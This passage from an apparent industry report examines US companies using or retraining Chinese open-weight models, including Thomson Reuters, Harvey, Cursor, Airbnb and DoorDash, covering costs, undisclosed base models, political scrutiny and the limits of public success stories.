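Lower running costs alone would take a long time to repay the investment. A job of 20,000 tokens in and 2,000 out costs $0.06 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, so $40 million would pay for about 670 million such jobs. Hron's other reason is ownership. He compared using outside models to renting a house, which builds no equity. The company's chief executive says Thomson matches the latest frontier models on a range of tasks, but the launch announcement contains no figures to support this. Jonathan Choi, a law professor who tried the model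 on questions from a tax course, preferred its answers to those of ChatGPT and Claude, though all three were correct.

Harvey, a legal software company whose investors include OpenAI, trained Kimi K3 further with Fireworks, an American host, and described the work in its *Tenet Research Preview*. Harvey gave the model about 1,750 practice cases, each with a short request from a partner and a folder of documents. A second model, Kimi K2.6, graded the finished work against a checklist written by lawyers, and training rewarded both high grades and efficiency in reaching them. The run used about 150 Nvidia chips for two months, or about 216,000 chip-hours. Even at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an older chip, that would cost about $430,000, not counting the lawyers' pay. Harvey used no customer data.

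The resulting model, Tenet, completed almost twice as many tasks as plain K3 on the part of Harvey's own benchmark kept out of training, a gain of 9 percentage points. This implies that plain K3 passed about one task in ten and Tenet about one in five. The scores are low because a task counts only if the work meets every item on its checklist, which has 50 items on average. Tenet also ranked first on a second set of 50 contract tasks, where its 2-point gain over K3 amounts to one task.

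Some of the gains come from Harvey's software. On a corporate law test from the company Mercor, K3's score rose from 58.8% to 67.5% when it ran in that software, with no extra training. Harvey compares Tenet, running in the same software, with the scores Mercor published for other models.

Results on narrower tasks look stronger. Harvey also trained GLM-5.2 to fill in review tables, which extract facts from as many as 10,000 documents. The trained model's answers scored 3.6 points higher than the best rival's and its citations 12.1 points higher, at about a tenth of the cost. Harvey sells the product and ran the tests, but the direction of the results fits AT&T's experience that a smaller or older open model trained for a narrow job can beat a better general model at it.

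K3's licence could complicate the plan. Companies that sell access to the model as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million in twelve months, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Harvey earns more than $350 million a year, so it would need an agreement if its legal assistant counts as such a service.

### Undisclosed base models

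The most public dispute over an undisclosed Chinese base model involves Cursor, the coding tool made by Anysphere. When Cursor launched its first Composer model, Willison noticed that the company did not disclose in its description whether it had started from someone else's weights. A Cursor researcher avoided the question when asked directly.

Composer 2 followed in March 2026. Within hours, a developer called Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays outgoing requests and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor blocked the method but confirmed the finding the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger said not mentioning Kimi had been a mistake. Lee Robinson, another Cursor executive, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into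 the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

The size of the fraction does not matter to a customer whose contracts exclude Chinese-developed models, and it does not show whether Cursor's own training removed any unwanted behaviour from Kimi.

Thomson Reuters was more open. Hron named Qwen in an interview, and charts in its *Thomson technical report* compare the new model with Qwen3.5. However, the announcement described the starting point only as "a strong open-source foundation", so a law firm that read nothing else wouldn't have learned the origin of the model reading its documents.

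Airbnb has changed how it describes its use of these models. In 2025 its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company relied on Qwen, which was "fast and cheap", for customer service. In April 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) quoted those words in a letter demanding an explanation. Chesky replied in May that Airbnb was not Alibaba's customer, gave Chinese companies no data and used a variety of open models, some of them American, as Lung reports for Bloomberg. By July Airbnb was telling CNBC that its models were overwhelmingly American in origin, according to Enterprise DNA. Airbnb may have replaced Qwen, or only changed what it emphasises.

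Sataua reports that DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang praised a Moonshot model in July for "better quality" at a "cheaper cost". The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had also received a letter by the end of that month. Uber, whose chief executive said that it had used up a year's AI budget in a quarter, didn't answer when NPR asked whether it used Chinese models. Its silence doesn't show whether it does, but a company that uses them has little to gain by saying so.

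### Refusals and reversals

Refusals are harder to find because companies seldom announce them. Jon Gordner runs Comment.io, a weeks-old startup that makes a document editor for programmers and AI agents. Gordner told NPR that saving a few dollars on a cheaper model wasn't worth two or three more weeks spent fixing its mistakes. Comment.io buys Claude and OpenAI models through monthly subscriptions, which Gordner believes the sellers subsidise heavily. If those discounts end, the company plans to evaluate Chinese models. Gordner's refusal therefore depends on price as well as quality, and the usual comparisons of API rates leave out the subscription price that Comment.io pays.

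Customers can also keep their suppliers from using a model. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that in October the US government banned DeepSeek from its agencies, widening earlier bans that covered the Pentagon and a few other bodies. A company like Lindy would probably need a different default model to sell to one of those agencies.

No well-known adopter seems to have announced a full return to proprietary models. Cursor may be the first large adopter to stop using a Chinese base model. It built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, but it is training a much larger successor from scratch with SpaceX and xAI, using ten times as much computing, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Hron said that Thomson Reuters is not necessarily tied to Qwen. Companies that retrain a model can switch to a different base,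 but they then have to repeat much of the training and testing.

### How far the cases can be generalised

| Company | Work moved | Model | Route | Claimed result | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy | Email and calendar assistant | DeepSeek V4-Flash | American host | About 90% cheaper on moved traffic | Its chief executive and an engineer |
| Coinbase | Engineers' routine tasks | GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 | Own servers | AI spending down by nearly half, with other changes | Its chief executive |
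| Thomson Reuters | Legal document review | Thomson, from Qwen3.5 | Retrained weights | On par with frontier models on some tasks | Its chief executive |
| Harvey | Long legal tasks, as a preview | Tenet, from Kimi K3 | Retrained with an American host | Almost twice K3's pass rate | Harvey and Fireworks |
| Cursor | Coding agent | Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5 | Retrained weights | Up to 10 times more efficient than similar models, for version 2.5 | Cursor |
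| Airbnb | Customer service | Qwen, among others | American providers | "Fast and cheap" | Its chief executive |
| AT&T | Older applications and easy requests | Gemma, Nemotron and other American models | Own router | 80–90% cheaper in some uses | Its chief data officer |
| Tinder | Some users' requests | Not named | Not named | None yet | Its chief technology officer |

These cases are good evidence that an American company can run a real product on a Chinese model, and they show how firms overcome common objections from vendor reviews. Lindy, Coinbase and Airbnb kept their text away from Chinese companies by using American hosts or their own servers. Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen to counter political bias and let customers choose another model. Lindy addressed concerns about quality with tests and a slow rollout.

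Public stories about companies adopting Chinese models can't show how common such use is, or how often it works. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that try a Chinese model, 30 keep it and 70 go back to their previous one. If ten of the 30 announce their success and two of the 70 admit their failure, 83% of the twelve public stories are successes, although the true rate was 30%. Fear of letters from Congress has the opposite effect, because it leads some companies to hide their successes. The stories could therefore understate how many companies use these models even while overstating the success rate.

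The companies that publicly discuss using these models have commercial reasons to do so. Škvorc's article ends with a recruitment pitch, and Fireworks sells the training service that Harvey used. Most of the named adopters are software firms with engineers who can build tests and routers, and an ordinary manufacturer or retailer may lack such engineers. Kulp found in August that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies.

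Larger and more ordinary companies have at least started to discuss them. American companies mentioned open models about six times as often in earnings calls and investor meetings in August and September 2026 as a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm AlphaSense cited by 机器之心. The count covers open models from every country. The bank PNC and the freight company C.H. Robinson were among those that spoke publicly about using open models.
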